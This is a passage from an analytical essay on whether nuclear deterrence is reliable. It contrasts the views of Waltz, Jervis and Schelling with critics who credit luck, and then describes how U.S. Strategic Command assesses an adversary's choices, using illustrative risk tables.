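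Waltz also thought deterrence required only that leaders have an "aversion to running catastrophic risks", not that they be rational. He saw this aversion even in rulers whom Westerners called mad. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped goading Britain once British troops looked likely to arrive. In Waltz's judgement, Hitler calculated realistically until 1939 and would almost surely have avoided acts that immediately threatened Germany with mass death.

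The weapons must meet conditions too. Part of the force must appear able to survive an attack, and its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm. Nobody should be able to set the weapons off by accident or without authority.

### Why superiority stops mattering

Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, developed the idea into the theory of the nuclear revolution. If both sides have secure second-strike forces, neither can win a nuclear war, however many weapons it has. The United States had about ten thousand strategic warheads in 1981 and the Soviet Union about six thousand, and Waltz thought the difference made neither country better or worse off. When neither side can win militarily, the outcome of a dispute depends on which side cares more, usually the one defending what it already has. Avey (2023), reviewing the theory and its critics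 in *Just Like Yesterday?*, writes that Jervis thought defenders had this advantage before nuclear weapons too, but that it was "magnified by mutual vulnerability".

Second-strike forces also make panic less likely. The economist Thomas Schelling compared two frightened governments to an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fire for fear that the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears could keep increasing each other until two rational governments went to war. In the first model he tried, either both sides stayed calm or both were certain to attack, with no gradual build-up of fear.

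The tipping point depends on how much a first strike would reduce a country's losses. Suppose a country would lose 1,000 if its enemy struck first, 990 from retaliation if it struck first itself, and nothing if neither attacked. Striking first makes sense only if its leader is more than 99 per cent sure that an attack is coming. If better weapons could cut the losses from retaliation to 300, the tipping point would fall to 30 per cent. The country would suffer less in a war, but its leaders would have a reason to start one on much weaker evidence.

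Supporters of the theory concluded from this that arms races would be pointless, that allies and strategic territory would matter less, and that crises would become rare because challengers would learn that they usually lose. The nuclear-armed states have not behaved this way, a point made in all four of the recent books that Avey reviews. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that the ability of arsenals to survive an attack has varied over time, and that more accurate weapons, better sensors, data processing and artificial intelligence are now eroding it. They also argue that a small force can deter in peacetime but become a prime target once a war begins. The Soviet arsenal of the 1950s made an American attack less likely, but it would have greatly increased the damage to the Soviet Union if war had come.

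All four books nevertheless accept that major war between nuclear-armed states has become less likely. Their evidence therefore counts more against the prediction that rivalry would end than against the prediction of peace. But rivalry can weaken the conditions for peace, since a government that spends decades looking for its opponent's submarines may eventually find them.

The defender's advantage is also less reliable than it sounds, because both governments may think they are defending the status quo. Waltz conceded that deterrence does not work where territorial claims are "shadowy and disputed". Such disputes are among the most likely to cause a crisis.

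### How a war nobody wants can work as a threat

It is hard to believe that a president would start an all-out nuclear war over a blockade or the loss of a small territory abroad. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) explained how such a war could deter smaller acts of aggression even if no president would choose it. He called the mechanism a "threat that leaves something to chance".

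His simplest example is two people in a rowing boat. One says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," and the other doesn't believe it. But if the first starts rocking the boat so that it might capsize, the second has a reason to row, even though neither has decided to drown.

A crisis between nuclear powers can work in a similar way. One government makes an aggressive move, and the other raises the alert level of its forces as a precaution. The first then does the same. Officers on both sides are now watching for an attack and have reason to react quickly, so a false alarm, a moment of panic or a misread manoeuvre is more likely to start a war than before. The aggressor can see that its own move created this danger and that backing down would reduce it. If it expects this in advance, it may never make the move. The threat of war is believable because it does not depend on a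 leader choosing to start one.

Schelling also worked out how large the risk should be. Suppose that an aggressor gains 1 if its move succeeds and loses 1,000 in a nuclear war. As in the attack calculation, a risk of war just above 0.1 per cent is enough to deter it. The defender gets 0 if it makes no threat, gains 1 if the aggressor holds back, and loses 1,000 in a war. Suppose also a 5 per cent chance that the aggressor will go ahead whatever the risk, perhaps because it has misread the warning or lost control of an ally. The table applies Schelling's formula to these invented numbers.

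| Risk of war if the aggressor goes ahead | Is a normal aggressor deterred? | Average result for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | No | −0.5 |
| 1% | Yes | +0.45 |
| 5% | Yes | −1.55 |
| 100% | Yes | −49.05 |

Threatening certain war is a terrible choice, because a 5 per cent chance that the threat fails far outweighs the benefit of success. Threatening a 1 per cent risk of war deters the same aggressor and leaves the defender better off. The useful range of risk is 0.1 to 1.9 per cent.

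In practice the defender cannot choose a percentage and announce it. It has to do something that makes the situation harder to control, such as sending troops into a disputed area, and this creates some danger before the other side has had time to respond. Schelling compared the defender to a driver who tries to make an armed hitchhiker throw away his gun by driving dangerously fast. They may crash before the hitchhiker complies. For the same reason, he described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, rather than the usual cliff edge where a leader can look down and decide whether to jump. A government may slip on the slope despite its best efforts and drag its adversary down with it.

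Colby values limited nuclear options because a president might order them. In Schelling's account, much of their effect would come from the risk that they would start a larger war. An adversary who was sure the exchange would stay limited would fear only the damage from the strike itself. A government that is losing a limited war may therefore want a moderate risk of all-out war to remain.

### How close the near-misses came

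If crises easily slip out of control, the historical record should contain examples. Bruno Tertrais, the deputy director of a French strategic research institute, thinks that popular accounts exaggerate them. In *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), he examined dozens of episodes, including 12 technical incidents, and concluded that none had come very close to nuclear war and that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons had been careful. The historian Francis Gavin also warns against alarmism. In *How Dangerous?* (2020), he suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

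A false alarm can be frightening without coming close to causing a launch. A faulty computer may report incoming missiles, but war follows only if the other sensors fail to contradict it, the officers believe it and a leader decides to fire. If each check stops nine in ten of the false alarms that reach it, one in a thousand leads to war. Someone who hears only about the alarm will think the world came much closer to war than it did.

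That calculation assumes that each check works as well in a crisis as in calm periods. Officers who expect an attack are more likely to believe a warning, and so is the leader they report to. If each check stopped only half of the false alarms that reached it, one in eight would get through. A count of episodes that mixes tense months with calm ones may therefore be a poor guide to the tense ones.

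Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* takes the opposite view of the near-misses, crediting luck and individuals who often disobeyed protocol. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a safeguard. An officer's refusal to believe a warning on the screen can be evidence that the system includes sensible people, or that it would have failed with someone else on duty.

### Leaders who see no way out

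Fear restrains a leader who can compare outcomes and still has something to save. Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, imagined Soviet leaders launching a first strike to rescue a failing regime after a disastrous defeat or a spreading revolt. In the earlier calculation, such leaders have a very high *S*, the loss expected from holding back.

Waltz replied by asking how a nuclear attack on a country able to retaliate could save any regime. He also asked how the Soviet Union would have got into such a position, since the last thing its opponents would want was to "make a nuclear nation feel desperate".

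The first reply works well against an all-out strike, which would add destruction without averting defeat, but less well against the limited attack that Richard and Colby worry about. A leader who destroys one port may hope the shock will end the war before the regime falls.

The second reply depends on the opponents' restraint. Waltz thought that nobody could demand the unconditional surrender of a nuclear power, and that no country would press one to the point of decisive defeat. For that restraint to hold, American officers would have to stop a successful conventional campaign before it threatened the enemy's regime. They might not know where that point was, and the enemy's leaders might think the Americans had already passed it.

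Waltz also hoped that subordinates would refuse a desperate ruler. Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare early in 1945 and nobody obeyed. But an enemy who expected crews to refuse an order might doubt that they would retaliate at all. A state that trains crews to retaliate without hesitation can't easily count on them to disobey a ruler who has lost his mind.

A false warning creates the same kind of desperation in a leader who was never reckless. Waltz's second condition, that a force should not have to fire early to survive, was meant to prevent this. American submarines meet it, but the silo missiles that the United States keeps ready to launch under attack do not. Yet keeping those missiles ready also creates some of the uncertainty Waltz relied on. He argued that a Soviet attack on the silos would be foolish partly because Soviet leaders could not rule out an American launch on warning.

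### The danger has to be real

Schelling's mechanism has the same difficulty. If two governments had perfect control of their forces, and both knew it, neither would have reason to fear that a crisis might get out of control. In his account, the possibility of an accident, a misreading or a panic deters governments, but any of these could also start the war. If Tertrais is right that leaders and safeguards can be trusted in a crisis, a challenger has less to fear from starting one.

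Defenders can reply that the risk doesn't have to be large. In the example above, a risk just above one in a thousand deters an ordinary aggressor, and no government could make its forces safe enough to bring the risk clearly below that level, so nobody has to leave a faulty computer unrepaired to keep deterrence working. Schelling himself wrote that one generally wants to keep the likelihood of inadvertent war to a minimum. On this view, the near-misses could all have been far from war and still have frightened leaders enough to deter them.

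This is the strongest part of the case, but it applies best to minor crises. Suppose the aggressor would lose 20 by backing down, which is less than the loss of a border province in the earlier table. The risk needed to deter it rises from 0.1 to 2.1 per cent. The threat stops being worthwhile for the defender at 1.9 per cent, so no level of risk is both high enough to deter the aggressor and low enough for the defender to accept. If the defender's stake also rises to 20, it can sensibly accept a risk of up to 38 per cent. Deterrence is then possible again, but the defender has to create a risk of at least 2.1 per cent.

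Such risks add up if governments go ahead anyway. If each crisis carried a 0.1 per cent risk of war, it would take almost 700 crises before a war became more likely than not, while at 2.1 per cent it would take 33. Getting through one crisis also does not show that the danger was small. Schelling compared a government that draws this conclusion to someone who survives one play of Russian roulette and decides that the game is safe.

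Jervis and Schelling also give different reasons for expecting peace. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) notes that scholars agree little about the logic of nuclear crises. Leaders who follow Jervis see that superiority is useless and avoid confrontations, while those who follow Schelling may start or prolong one because the shared danger could make the other side give way. Avey points out that war becomes more likely if both sides do this at once, and that a defender who really had the stronger resolve would not need to take such risks. He thinks the peace can still hold because the fear of unintended escalation makes leaders less willing to take them at all. That is plausible, but it depends on each new leader having this fear before going through a crisis.

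This view allows that deterrence can fail. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, quotes Jervis's phrase "great security and enormous insecurity" for a world in which nuclear war is very unlikely because it would be so terrible, yet always possible. The Carnegie Endowment argued in March 2025 that expecting deterrence to work "without fail" for another eighty years was asking too much of people and machines. Waltz might have agreed, since he wrote that nobody could say nuclear weapons would never be used.

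Waltz was less alarmed than most people by the prospect of deterrence failing because he expected a failure to be small. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (Waltz, 1990), he rejected the belief that a breakdown of deterrence would mean Armageddon. According to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, he thought that "a few judiciously delivered warheads" would probably make both sides pull back. His confidence therefore depends on fear restraining both sides before the first nuclear explosion and again after it. Schelling was less sure about what would follow an explosion, writing that "nobody quite knows what happens" if one country explodes a nuclear weapon on another's territory.

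## The view that deterrence has survived partly by luck

Several scholars and former officers think that deterrence has survived partly by luck, because fear of nuclear war can restrain only leaders who know what is happening. A cautious president might still act on a false warning, misread an opponent, or command missile crews who have secretly altered their launch equipment. These critics accept that deterrence usually works, but worry that large nuclear forces will go on producing errors, and that a danger too small to notice in any one year becomes serious over many. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, agrees that deterrence makes a rational decision to start a nuclear war hard to imagine, but warns that miscalculation, accidents, unauthorised use and wrong information could still start one. Even a risk of one in 1,000 a year, his illustrative figure, adds up to almost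 10 per cent over a century.

### Accidents that nobody designed

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal* that four things went wrong at once. Operators could easily have handled any of them alone, and three had happened before. Together they produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half of the core melted, and the rest might have melted too if someone who arrived two hours later had not understood the problem.

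Perrow thought two properties made a system prone to such accidents. The first is *interactive complexity*, meaning that the parts affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee. The second is *tight coupling*, meaning that each step follows quickly from the last and leaves little time to intervene. A university has only the first property, since a dean can withdraw a bad decision, and a dam has only the second. In a system with both, small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident that no single mistake explains. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if very rare. He counted military early warning among the systems with both properties.

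He also described a dilemma that fits nuclear forces well. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because somebody must see the whole system and act fast. But if the system is also complex, authority should go to the people nearest the fault, because they may be the only ones who can understand it. The president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, but a junior officer at a radar station may be the only person who knows why the screen is wrong.

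Perrow did not claim that most disasters happen this way. He blamed avoidable mistakes for the Chernobyl explosion and for the gas leak that killed at least 4,000 people in Bhopal, India. He also stressed that a catastrophe needs many conditions to occur together. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly, but each lacked some other condition, such as a crowd downwind. A dangerous system can therefore run for decades without a disaster, and a long list of near-misses does not mean that one is close.

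### Why more safeguards can add danger

Sagan, an American political scientist, applied Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified archives. He compared it with a more hopeful theory, based on organisations such as aircraft carriers that do dangerous work with few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists what these organisations are supposed to need: leaders who put safety first, independent backups, authority for the people closest to a problem, constant training and a habit of learning from near-misses. Sagan thought the American nuclear record fitted Perrow's theory better. One reason may be practice, since a carrier's crew launches aircraft every day and learns from small errors, but no crew has ever fought a nuclear war.

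His best-known example concerns Thule in Greenland, where the United States built radars to detect Soviet missiles. If the radar links went dead, Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers, would not know whether the equipment had failed or an attack had begun. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) therefore installed sensors at the base to detect a nuclear explosion. Strategic Air Command wanted its own check, so it kept a B-52 circling overhead with thermonuclear weapons on board. In a chapter replying to Waltz, Sagan writes that nobody at headquarters imagined that the bomber might crash and one of its bombs explode. The accident could have cut the radar links, triggered the sensors and ended contact with the bomber, and all three would have looked like signs of a Soviet attack.

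In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule. There was no nuclear explosion, and the United States ended its airborne alert the next day, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. Sagan adds that Strategic Air Command still planned to fly armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

In engineering, a *common-mode error* is a fault that defeats several safeguards at once. As an invented example, suppose that each warning sensor gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and that one in 100 of those false alarms has a cause that affects every sensor, such as a fault in a shared computer. The table shows how often all the sensors would give a false alarm on the same day.

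| Sensors that must agree | If all faults are independent | If one false alarm in 100 has a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 day in 1,000 | 1 day in 1,000 |
| Two | 1 day in 1 million | 1 day in 91,000 |
| Three | 1 day in 1 billion | 1 day in 100,000 |

The second sensor is well worth having, but the third adds almost nothing. Officers who assumed the faults were independent would think the system 10,000 times safer than it was, so they might keep more weapons on alert.

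Backups can also work as intended. In November 1961, Strategic Air Command lost contact with both NORAD and the warning radars because supposedly independent lines ran through one relay station. Bomber crews started their engines. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation recounts that the command then reached a B-52 near Thule, whose crew radioed the radar station and helped clear up the confusion.

Sagan later made the same argument about guards at nuclear plants. Extra guards may share a weakness (common-mode error), leave the work to one another, or make managers confident enough to take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of the three effects, including common-mode error. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the argument is a reason to think carefully about how many guards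 to use but does not prove that more would fail to help; Bunn's point also applies to sensors.

Sagan also added politics inside the organisation to Perrow's theory. Waltz argued that governments have "every incentive" to take good care of their weapons. Sagan answered that the people who handle the weapons have incentives of their own. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them independently. When investigators came, someone altered the evidence so that senior commanders would not find out. Operators who expect blame have good reason to hide a mistake, and their superiors can dismiss an operator more easily than they can change a procedure.

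Careless routines can also expose the second-strike forces that Waltz's argument relies on. In the early 1970s the Soviet navy sent unencrypted messages to a missile submarine base through a cable on the seabed, and it had put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there. An American crew found and tapped the cable, and Sagan writes that the US Navy could then keep an attack submarine behind each Soviet missile submarine in the Pacific.

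### Blair on launching before the error is found

A false warning is much more dangerous if a government is ready to act before anyone can discover the mistake. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, argued for decades that the United States and the Soviet Union had put themselves in this position. The National Security Archive (2019) describes him as the most persistent and well-informed critic of launch on warning, the older name for launch under attack.

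Blair (2014) argues in *MAD Fiction* that the weakness lay in the command system. Secret American studies had concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill American leaders and destroy the means of sending orders. A submarine that survives an attack cannot retaliate if nobody can tell its crew to fire. Since neither government could count on retaliating after an attack, both prepared to launch on warning. But a missile from a submarine near the coast might reach Washington in six minutes, before the president could respond. Blair says that planners on both sides therefore came to prefer striking first. If so, the supposed stability of mutual deterrence depended on leaders not knowing, or not believing, how weak their own command systems were.

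A crisis makes errors harder to catch. According to Blair, NORAD gave equal weight during the Cold War to satellites, radars and intelligence about Soviet intentions, and positive signs from any two justified a high-confidence warning. A faulty satellite would have been the only sign of an attack in a quiet month, but in a crisis the intelligence might already have pointed to war, and the same fault would then have been enough to justify a high-confidence warning.

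After the Cold War, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. Blair thought this change superficial because it did not add even a second to the launch procedure. Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007) reproduces a passage in which he called the procedure "going to war by checklist". In 2014 he estimated that hundreds of land-based missiles could be launched within two minutes and hundreds more from submarines within twelve.

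He also gave an example of launch readiness preventing a safety fix. In the 1990s Pentagon investigators found that hackers could take over a transmitter used to send launch orders to submarines. The navy changed its rules so that crews would not immediately obey an unexpected order. Missile crews on land were not given the same rule, because they might have lost their missiles by waiting.

The Canadian Pugwash Group, a disarmament organisation, proposes that governments never launch nuclear weapons before one has exploded. Under this rule, a false warning could not start a war, because no explosion would follow it. The rule would not remove every risk, since an accident with the bomber at Thule could have caused a nuclear explosion.

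In *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010), Ford, a former US arms control official, worries that taking missiles off alert might weaken deterrence. He would rather give presidents more time by improving missile defences and making the command system harder to destroy. But he also writes that these improvements would create a credible option of waiting out an attack "arguably for the first time in decades", and so concedes much of Blair's case.

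### How leaders misread each other

Good equipment does not help if leaders misunderstand what they see. In *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985), written with Jervis, the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein studied conflicts in which deterrence should have worked. Stein found that Egyptian leaders attacked Israel in October 1973, although they knew Israel was stronger, because they found the existing situation intolerable. Israeli intelligence officers saw the Egyptian army gathering but were sure that Egypt would not attack until it had better aircraft, so they took the build-up for an exercise. Lebow found similar errors before the Falklands War. Argentina's rulers, who were in trouble at home, persuaded themselves that Britain would not fight, and British leaders discounted the signs of an invasion. Lebow and Stein argue that leaders who badly need a policy to succeed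 tend to dismiss evidence that it will fail.

Waltz could reply that these leaders would have been more careful if they had faced nuclear retaliation. Lebow and Stein's *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994) partly answers this objection, because it describes a confrontation between the superpowers later that October. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told President Nixon that the Soviet Union might act alone to enforce a ceasefire. American officials feared that Soviet troops were about to leave for Egypt and raised the alert level of US forces around the world, including nuclear forces. After interviewing former Soviet officials, Lebow and Stein concluded that Moscow had not intended to send troops and that its leaders could not understand the reason for the alert. If they are right, Americans could credit deterrence with preventing an intervention that Moscow had not planned.

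But Brezhnev did not answer with an alert, and Waltz would have expected that restraint. Lebow and Stein themselves thought that fear of nuclear war restrained both superpowers. They objected to governments adding threats and alerts, because these often frightened or provoked the other side.

More recent work applies psychology to Schelling's idea of a crisis as a shared risk. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott (2023) count a leader's possible loss of self-control, as well as accidents, among the sources of that risk. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* points to overconfidence and other biases, and notes that institutions do less to check overconfidence in countries ruled by one dominant person.

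### What Pelopidas means by luck

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, complains that officials have long admitted the role of luck while scholars have failed to account for it. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he counts good outcomes as luck when neither deterrence nor control over the weapons can explain them.

Suppose someone sends a missile crew a launch order by mistake. If the rules require the crew to seek confirmation, and this exposes the error, control has worked. If a storm cuts the radio link before the order arrives, the crew has been lucky. It is also luck if the rules require a launch and the crew refuses, because only a failure of control prevented disaster. All three outcomes have causes, but nobody arranged the causes of the lucky ones or can count on them next time.

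Pelopidas argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) that overconfidence in control is itself dangerous. His point is close to Schelling's comparison with Russian roulette.

### Failing often and failing at an unknown rate

Critics of deterrence sometimes confuse the claim that it fails often with the claim that nobody can know how often it would fail. The first claim is true only if "failure" includes conventional attacks, such as those of 1973 and 1982, as well as nuclear use.

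The second claim could be right even if deterrence is very safe. A bridge that no engineer has inspected may be sound, but its owner has no basis for saying how much weight it can carry. Perrow's theory has the same limit, because it implies that an accident will happen eventually but doesn't indicate whether to expect it in ten years or ten thousand.

Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can work out the rate. RAND, an American research organisation, found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. Hellman thinks the risk analysis that engineers use for nuclear reactors could help, though he admits that a crisis is harder to analyse than a cooling pump, which either works or doesn't. Pelopidas doubts that the important facts can ever be known.

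### How to tell reliability from luck

The system may have caught every dangerous error because it is good at catching them. Schelling gave this view some support in a 1960 essay, reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine as *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. "Accidents do not cause war," he wrote. "Decisions cause war." If people keep deciding not to fire, their judgement may be a dependable part of the system. Weiner (2023) says that in the usual account of these episodes, deterrence fails "safe", and contrasts this with Pelopidas's view that the good outcomes were coincidences.

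An officer's good judgement is a designed safeguard if the armed forces choose and train officers to doubt a single warning. But if the rules told the officer to report an attack, and most colleagues would have done so, the country was lucky in who was on duty. The outcome is the same in both cases, so counting the errors caught cannot show whether they were caught by design or by luck.

Knowing which check stopped each error would help show how reliable the checks are. Suppose a system has five independent checks, each of which stops nine errors in ten. Of 100 errors, about 90 should end at the first check, nine at the second and one at the third. Almost none should reach the fifth. If historians found several that did, the checks must be weaker, or less independent, than their designers believed. Researchers would need records of routine errors as well as frightening ones, but armed forces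 rarely publish the routine ones.

Drills could provide more evidence. If many different crews rejected realistic false warnings, including during periods of tension, a good outcome would not depend on who was on duty. Whether the same faults recur also matters, and the known evidence on that is mixed. The navy's new rule for submarine crews is a sign of learning, but Sagan found that commanders left the relevant procedures unchanged after the safety failures of 1962 and repeated many of the risky operations in the 1973 alert.

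Blair cites a document listing 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1968, none of which caused a full nuclear explosion. The safety devices clearly helped. But if each accident had carried a 2 per cent chance of such an explosion, the odds of getting through all 32 without one would still have been about even.

Sagan's verdict is less pessimistic than his reputation suggests. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes him as writing that the US military had controlled its nuclear weapons "with less success than we knew" but with more "than we should have reasonably expected".

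### Where the three views part

| Disputed point | The planners | Those who trust in fear | Those who see luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure how reliable deterrence is? | Yes, at least roughly. Richard said his command measured the risk every day. | A precise figure matters little, since even a small chance of ruin deters. | Not from the peaceful record alone. Hellman thinks risk analysis could help, while Pelopidas doubts it. |
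| How do leaders act in a crisis? | They weigh the consequences, so a believable threat can change their minds. | They become more cautious as war gets closer. | They may misread the other side and dismiss warnings, even when they are afraid. |
| Does good design catch warning errors? | Largely, through separate sensors and trained officers. | Usually, and a force that can survive an attack leaves time to check. | Sometimes. Chance has stopped others, and launch readiness leaves little time to find them. |
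| What does the long peace prove? | Strong, well-maintained forces have kept the risk low. | Fear of nuclear war restrains even bitter rivals. | Less than it seems to, because luck could have produced the same record. |
| Could a nuclear war stay limited? | Possibly, and the president needs limited options in case it can. | Waltz expected both sides to pull back early. Schelling was unsure. | Probably not reliably, because leaders would have little time and might lose contact with their forces. |

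## How defence departments judge whether deterrence will hold

U.S. Strategic Command's *Deterrence Operations Joint Operating Concept* (2006), a guide for American commanders, tells analysts not to try to predict what an adversary will do. They should instead work out how the choice between acting and holding back looks to the adversary's leaders, and which American actions would make holding back look better. This method is more modest than the percentage forecast suggested by Admiral Richard's statement that his command measured the risk of deterrence failure every day.

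### Working out an adversary's choice

Planners begin by naming one adversary, one action and one set of circumstances. A leader considering chemical weapons at the start of a war is in a very different position from one considering nuclear weapons while losing it. Planners then estimate how the adversary's leader sees the gains from acting, the losses from acting and the consequences of restraint, which correspond to *G*, *L* and *S* in the earlier formula. Each has a size and a likelihood, and planners must also judge how willing the leader is to take risks.

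Strategic Command illustrates the method with Saddam Hussein. In early 1991 an American-led coalition was preparing to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and wanted to deter Saddam from using chemical weapons. Iraq had used them against Iran, so he had reason to think they would slow the coalition's advance, kill many of its soldiers and perhaps frighten some member governments into leaving.

The United States tried to influence all three parts of Saddam's calculation. It deployed defences against Iraq's Scud missiles, which reduced the benefit he could expect. President George H. W. Bush sent a letter warning that Americans would demand "the strongest possible response", which many observers took as a nuclear threat. The coalition also made clear that it wanted only to free Kuwait, so he could hope to stay in power if he held back.

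Strategic Command gives no numbers, but invented ones can illustrate how the factors combine. Suppose that Saddam values a successful chemical attack at 100 and the harm from retaliation at 200. At first he thinks the attack has a 50 per cent chance of success and retaliation has a 20 per cent chance of happening. The missile defences lower his estimate of the chance of success to 30 per cent, and Bush's letter raises his estimate of the chance of retaliation to 40 per cent.

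| American measures so far | Expected benefit of attacking | Expected cost of attacking | Net result of attacking | Result of holding back | Saddam's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40 | +10 | −60 | Attack |
| Missile defences | 30 | 40 | −10 | −60 | Attack |
| Defences and Bush's letter | 30 | 80 | −50 | −60 | Attack |
| Defences, letter and a limited war aim | 30 | 80 | −50 | −20 | Hold back |

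In the third row, Saddam loses much more than he gains by attacking, but he still prefers to attack because he expects to lose even more by holding back. Strategic Command explains Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 in the same way. Several senior Japanese officers expected to lose a long war, but Japan's leaders thought it would be worse to lose access to raw materials and, with it, the country's standing.

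Iraq did not use chemical weapons against the coalition, but its troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Bush's letter had warned Saddam against both actions with the same threat, so the threat alone cannot explain why he avoided one and ordered the other. He may have doubted that any president would use nuclear weapons in response to oil fires.

Small errors in the estimates can also reverse the answer. Suppose Saddam only partly believes the promise of a limited war and values holding back at −45. He still holds back, but only narrowly. If he also puts the chance of retaliation at 35 per cent instead of 40, the net value of attacking rises to −40, which is better than −45, so he attacks. No analyst in Washington could estimate Saddam's beliefs precisely enough to distinguish 35 per cent from 40. For this reason, Strategic Command calls it "virtually impossible" to find the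 point at which deterrence will fail.

### What Strategic Command says the method cannot do

The method applies only to deliberate attacks, not to accidents or automatic responses. Strategic Command warns that analysts may assume a foreign leader thinks like an American, a mistake known as mirror-imaging. Even after an adversary has held back, the United States may be unable to tell whether deterrence was the reason. The command says this could lead to "false confidence" in methods that had nothing to do with the outcome.

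Other difficulties are worst in a crisis. Leaders who fear an attack may go into hiding, where American messages might not reach them. Assessments take weeks or months, so in a fast-moving crisis a commander would have to rely on earlier work that might be out of date. Strategic Command warned that deterring an enemy from using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons while defeating its army "may prove to be impossible". Richard began giving similar warnings about a regional war with Russia or China 15 years later.

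If planners know too little about how an adversary thinks, the guide allows them to recommend defences or a pre-emptive attack instead of relying on deterrence. Defences are a sensible precaution, but pre-emption against a nuclear-armed state could start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent. Strategic Command concedes in a footnote that a force able to disarm an adversary might push the adversary's leaders to fire first.

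### The advice of 1995

Strategic Command had earlier taken a blunter approach. In 1993 its commander, General Lee Butler, asked an advisory group what would make a threat credible to a regional power. Paul Robinson of Sandia led the work, which resulted in the 1995 paper "Essentials of Post-Cold War Deterrence". Hans Kristensen, a researcher on nuclear forces, obtained the paper under the Freedom of Information Act and summarised it in *SAG Study*.

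Robinson's group wanted the United States to state exactly what it was trying to deter, without saying what it would permit. The group recommended staying vague about the response while leaving no doubt that the consequences would be terrible. It also wanted the threat to work on an adversary's "emotions" as well as his reason. The group's paper is best known for suggesting that adversaries should think the United States might become irrational and vindictive if they attacked its vital interests.

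The 1995 and 2006 documents both call for planners to find out what an adversary values, but they differ on whether threats should be vague. By 2006 Strategic Command had concluded that uncertainty about the response deters cautious leaders but may encourage reckless ones, who see a chance that nothing will happen to them. Planners therefore need to know which kind of leader they face before choosing between a vague threat and a precise one.

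The later document also emphasizes restraint much more. A leader who thinks the United States is vindictive may expect an attack whatever he does, which raises *S* as well as *L*.

### The commander's estimate of 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and its leaders made nuclear threats, Strategic Command had to make such judgements in a real crisis. In *Space and Missile Defense Imperatives*, a speech in Alabama on 11 August, Richard (2022) said that his staff had submitted the first real-world "commander's estimate" in the command's history. The estimate covered what it would take to maintain strategic deterrence in the crisis, a wider aim than avoiding nuclear war.

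In American military planning, a commander's "estimate" sets out possible courses of action and usually recommends one, but it need not include any probabilities. Richard could not discuss most of the estimate's contents, but he said the command had introduced a scale of readiness levels for the command network, similar to the levels for the armed forces, and had kept airborne command posts flying continuously for long periods. Both steps make it more likely that an order to retaliate would get through.

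Richard had already complained about how little deterrence expertise remained in the Department of Defense. In this speech he admitted that his own command's expertise was also "just not what it was at the end of the Cold War". He had a reason to stress the shortage, because he was asking universities and industry for help, but commanders seldom volunteer that their own staff have lost skills.

Richard also said his staff were "furiously" rewriting deterrence theory. In older theory, governments climb an escalation ladder one rung at a time, but Richard expected sudden jumps and chaotic behaviour. He thought a new version for two opponents was working "quite well" in the crisis, though Russia's restraint alone could not confirm this. He had no theory he trusted for three nuclear powers.

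### What a posture statement can measure

Each year the head of Strategic Command gives Congress a posture statement on the condition of the command's forces. Admiral Correll gave one to a House subcommittee on 17 March 2026, the day Kadlec announced the strategy review. These statements combine facts about American forces with judgements about foreign leaders, and the two need different kinds of evidence.

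One measure of readiness is the mission-capable rate, the share of a force that could carry out its mission on a given day. The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos, so a rate of 98 per cent would mean that about 392 were ready to fire. Inspectors can check this figure silo by silo, but deterrence also depends on whether leaders such as Xi Jinping expect a US president to fire the missiles, which inspectors cannot check.

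Judgements about leaders such as Xi come from intelligence and experience. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Journal of Policy & Strategy* (2026) reprinted part of Correll's statement alongside an article by five former participants in American nuclear reviews, including Franklin Miller and Vipin Narang. They write that American intelligence has reportedly found for five decades that leaders in Moscow and Beijing most value their regimes, security services, main military forces and arms industries. They argue that the United States should therefore be able to destroy all of these, which would require a somewhat larger force.

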